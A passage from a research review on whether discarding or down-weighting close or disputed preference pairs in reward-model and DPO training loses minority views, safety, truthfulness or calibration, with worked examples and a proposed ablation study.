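| Wide average quality gaps, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Comparison of 21 datasets |
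| Dropping slight preferences, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Stated as a rule |
| Dropping pairs that average zero, Wang and colleagues | Reason given, no ablation |
| Minimum score gaps, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Stated as a rule |

The gains in the first four rows are for reward models on different benchmarks, so their sizes aren't comparable. Outside researchers could test whether excluding near-ties helps, because HelpSteer3-Preference includes the pairs NVIDIA left out of training. They could train one reward model without those pairs and another with them recorded as ties, then compare how well each ranks responses that differ only slightly.

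## Tests of what discounting loses

Critics of discounting fear that a model trained this way will ignore minority views, behave less safely, misjudge how strong preferences are, or miss small differences in content. A model can have any of these problems and still have a good average win rate. A few studies come closer to measuring them, but none isolates the effect of discounting pairs that people barely distinguish.

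### Throwing away disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Each person scored five responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity and four other qualities. The 1,761 responses received about three ratings each, and raters gave different scores in 85% of cases.

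The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers. The table shows the average change in toxicity after training, so a more negative number is better.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
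| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. A small training set weakens the evidence from the poor result for unanimous ratings. Only about 260 responses had unanimous ratings, whereas the first row used all 5,475 ratings. A model trained on 260 responses chosen at random might have improved just as little, and the paper's main text describes no such control.

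Averaging the ratings and using only the first rater's score are easier to compare, because both give one score per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 57% more than using the first rater's score. But averaging hides disagreement, so this is stronger evidence for collecting several opinions to reduce noise than for preserving dissent. Keeping every rating separate improved the result by only another 0.013.

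The researchers also merged the five-point scale into three points (disagree, neutral, agree), and then into two by dropping the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Dropping the neutral ratings resembles filtering out close calls, although a neutral rating of one response isn't the same as a near-tie between two. It also left less training data.

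None of these results shows whether the trained models served minorities worse, because one AI judge scored all the answers. Another experiment shows that it matters whose ratings a developer keeps. With equal numbers of ratings, models trained on women's judgements were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, a difference of about a seventh of the full effect of training. But the researchers didn't ask either group to judge the models.

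### More than one acceptable answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking a single winner can discard a valid answer. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself was formed in 1963. The researchers had 20 Malaysian participants rate responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses and three raters, who could accept any number of the responses.

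On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. That figure is hard to interpret because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of real support. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, two of three raters accepted a response because it balanced moral principle with career obligations, and single-winner selection would discard that response.

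Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study can't show what a model would lose. Nor is it clear evidence for giving every label full weight. If people accept both responses but have to choose one, DPO trains the model to make the other relatively less likely. Filtering out the pair or training it as a tie avoids that, so discounting could protect an acceptable answer. The danger to minorities is greater when most people accept only one response and a minority accepts only the other.

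### Reliability scores and consistent dissenters

Some methods discount annotators as well as pairs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes RGPO, which estimates how reliable each annotator is. It infers the correct label for each pair from the votes, measures how often each annotator matches the inferred labels, and uses those rates to infer the labels again. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, then drops the pairs it classifies as ties.

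RGPO gives the remaining pairs different weights. If p is the share of votes for response A, with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability and ties left out, then

s = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ · (1 + tanh(s/λ))

Here s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ controls how much the weight depends on agreement. An evenly split pair still has a weight of one half.

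On the MultiPref dataset, RGPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3%, and its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain came from the new labels and the dropped ties. Weighting by agreement without the reliability estimates gave 35.8% and 42.5%. RGPO counted 29% of pairs as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% under ordinary vote counting. The researchers tested RGPO only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which are general benchmarks, so the results don't show whose preferences the extra dropped pairs contained.

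An annotator's reliability score can fall because they are careless or because they consistently hold a minority view. Suppose ten equally careful annotators each click their preferred response 90% of the time. On 70% of pairs, all ten prefer the same response. The other 30% concern family disputes, where eight favour advice that puts personal freedom first and two favour advice that puts duty to parents first.

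The method will almost always infer the majority's preference as the correct label. The two dissenters match it 90% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 10% of the time on family disputes. Leaving ties aside, their reliability is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66

The other eight score 0.90. An annotator who chose wrongly on 34% of all pairs would get the same score as the dissenters.

When the vote on a family dispute splits eight to two, the reliability scores reduce the dissenters' share from 20% to 15.5%. The vote now looks closer to unanimous, so s rises from 0.28 to 0.38. With λ = 1, the pair's weight rises from 0.64 to 0.68, and training pushes slightly harder towards the majority view.

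The low scores also affect pairs that have nothing to do with family. Suppose three annotators label an ordinary pair, and the two dissenters choose A while the third person chooses B. Since all three are equally careful, A is the better response with a probability of 90%. But the method calculates the odds in favour of B as

(0.90 / 0.10) ÷ (0.66 / 0.34)² = 2.4

It therefore gives B a probability of 70% and trains on the wrong label.

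A developer could detect the problem by checking how an annotator's disagreements are spread across topics. The careless annotator disagrees on about a third of the pairs in every topic, while the dissenters disagree mainly on family disputes. Scoring reliability separately for each topic would restore the dissenters' influence on ordinary pairs. For the family disputes, the developer would need a model that allows more than one answer, such as a reward model that predicts a range of opinions.

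Huang, Zong and colleagues say that their inferred preference isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but RGPO still trains on one winner per pair. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity. As a result, one "reliability score" may combine the choices of many people.

### Safety and truthfulness

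Pang and colleagues argue for keeping difficult pairs, citing *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that filtering them out can harm a model's trustworthiness. That study mainly compares DPO with a reinforcement learning method, and it filtered pairs by safety, not difficulty.

The researchers used SafeRLHF, a dataset that records whether each response is safe. If both responses were safe, they labelled the more helpful one as the winner. Otherwise, they chose the safer one. They then trained a Llama 2 7B model with DPO on three versions of the data. Helpfulness scores are relative to a published model called Beaver, and higher is better.

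| Training data | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs where both responses were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs where both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness, probably because their labels had rewarded an unsafe answer. Removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model safer still but much less helpful. Those were the only pairs whose labels rewarded helpfulness, so the loss is unsurprising and doesn't depend on how close the comparisons were. It does show that a pair tied on one value can still be needed to learn another.

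A method that limits the influence of contradicted labels has also done well on safety tests. In March 2026, Liu, Yang and colleagues proposed winsorized DPO (wDPO), which they later revised under the title *CompassDPO* (2026). Winsorizing pulls extreme values back to a limit instead of discarding them. The revised method softly limits the influence of pairs with very high losses. After a warm-up, it also weakens updates from a small share of pairs that conflict with what the model has learned.

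Liu, Yang and colleagues report a win rate of 90.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Across four models, they found improvements over DPO on this and other safety tests, especially when they had deliberately flipped some labels. This is evidence that limiting the influence of suspect labels needn't make a model less safe. It doesn't show the effect of discounting close calls, such as a choice between two ways of declining a request, because limiting high losses doesn't affect most near-ties. Plain DPO also carries a risk when the responses are very similar, because likelihood displacement can weaken refusals even if the label is correct.

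The results on truthfulness are less reassuring. Pang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their results table includes Selective DPO, which drops the hardest half of the data, and MixDPO, which fine-tunes on the close pairs.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.2 | 42.9 |
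| DPO on all pairs | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Selective DPO | 53.9 | 46.0 |
| MixDPO | 55.5 | 52.1 |

With Mistral, Selective DPO lost about 70% of the improvement DPO had achieved. It scored slightly higher than the DPO model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it hadn't become worse at everything. This is some of the most direct evidence that filtering can make a model less truthful. But Llama showed no such loss, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dropping difficult pairs from that of training on half as much data. Pang and colleagues also used DPO models that other researchers had trained, so differences in training settings may have contributed.

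### Benchmarks of subtle differences

If discounting makes a model miss fine distinctions, a test made of such distinctions should reveal it. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, is the closest to this. According to *RightDiff* (2026), it targets two weaknesses: insensitivity to subtle differences in content and a bias towards polished style. It has 129 prompts in chat, 529 in mathematics, 228 in coding and 441 in safety.

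*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how the benchmark separates content from style. Each correct and incorrect response comes in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with added formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the incorrect response has it in the three hard ones, and both have the same style in the remaining three. The overall score gives the four subject areas equal weight, so each chat prompt counts about four times as much as a mathematics prompt.

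A reward model that relies on length will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. The benchmark is therefore useful for checking whether a discounting method has removed correct labels that went against a model's stylistic biases. For example, a method that discounts contradicted labels might discard a pair in which a short, correct answer beat a long, wrong one. A model trained on the remaining pairs should then do worse on the hard comparisons.

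RM-Bench is less suited to measuring weak preferences, because people who notice the error in one response will mostly agree on which response is better. Every comparison also has one accepted answer, so the benchmark can't show whether a model has lost a minority view.

Scores on this kind of test also become outdated quickly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, as close to saturated. It reports scores of about 64% for GPT-4o and leading reward models on JudgeBench, a harder test of objective judgements. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how the best current models would do.

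Recent papers use RM-Bench to test other ways of improving reward models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to test models that write out an evaluation before scoring. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to suppress a reward model's internal features related to formatting. Across six reward models, this reduced formatting bias while leaving scores stable on comparisons with identical formatting. Developers may therefore be able to correct formatting bias without discarding any preference pairs. But no one appears to have published RM-Bench scores for the same reward model trained with and without close calls.

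### Whether models know how close a call is

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. When it gives response A a 60% chance of winning, about 60% of people should choose A. Discounting could damage calibration without changing accuracy on RM-Bench, which depends only on how the model ranks each pair. For example, deleting upsets exaggerates preferences but can leave every pair in the right order.

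Some discounting methods are designed to prevent overconfidence. Kim and colleagues show that DPO-PRO is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for being too confident when the preference signal is weak. However, their tests compare the quality of the trained models' answers, and a higher win rate doesn't show that a model's probabilities match people's choices. Too strong a penalty would make the model underconfident, so that it treats real preferences as ties.

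### The missing comparison

The direct test would train the same model on the same data with and without discounting, then measure how well each version reflects different groups and judges new close calls. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers could start with a dataset that has several labels per pair and identifies its annotators, such as MultiPref, and compare four versions of the training data:

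- All pairs at full weight.
- All pairs except the close calls.
- All pairs except an equal number chosen at random.
- All pairs, with the close calls recorded as ties.

The third version would show how much of any loss comes from having less data. Each version would need several training runs, because scores can vary by several points between random seeds. The researchers could then add versions trained with robust loss functions such as Hölder-DPO, which discount contradicted labels instead of close calls.

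Each test pair would need many labels. Even with 25 labels per pair, more than 40% of exact ties would split at least 15 to 10 by chance. Researchers should therefore use one set of labels to choose the close calls and a fresh set to score the models.

The test wouldn't require knowing the majority view on every pair. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of 500 test pairs, and each pair has 25 fresh labels. A model that identifies the majority's choice on 75% of the pairs would agree with 55% of the labels, on average. A model that identifies it on 65% would agree with 53%. Each score would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the test could probably distinguish the two models. *Artificial Hivemind* already includes 500 pairs with 25 labels each, though not all of them are close calls.

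The researchers should also report results for each group, because the average can hide low agreement with a minority. If the ten annotators in the earlier example never misclicked, a model that always followed the majority would match 94% of all their votes but only 70% of the dissenters' votes.

Agreement alone would still not distinguish a model that predicts an 80–20 split on family disputes from one that predicts 99–1, because both favour the majority's response, even though the second gives the minority's response almost no probability. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a person's actual choice, would separate them. For a dissenter's vote, it would be 1.6 for the first model and 4.6 for the second.

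Finally, people from each group should compare the answers the trained models write. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the models that wrote the best answers were not the best at predicting preferences, so a model could keep a fine distinction when ranking other answers but lose it when writing its own.
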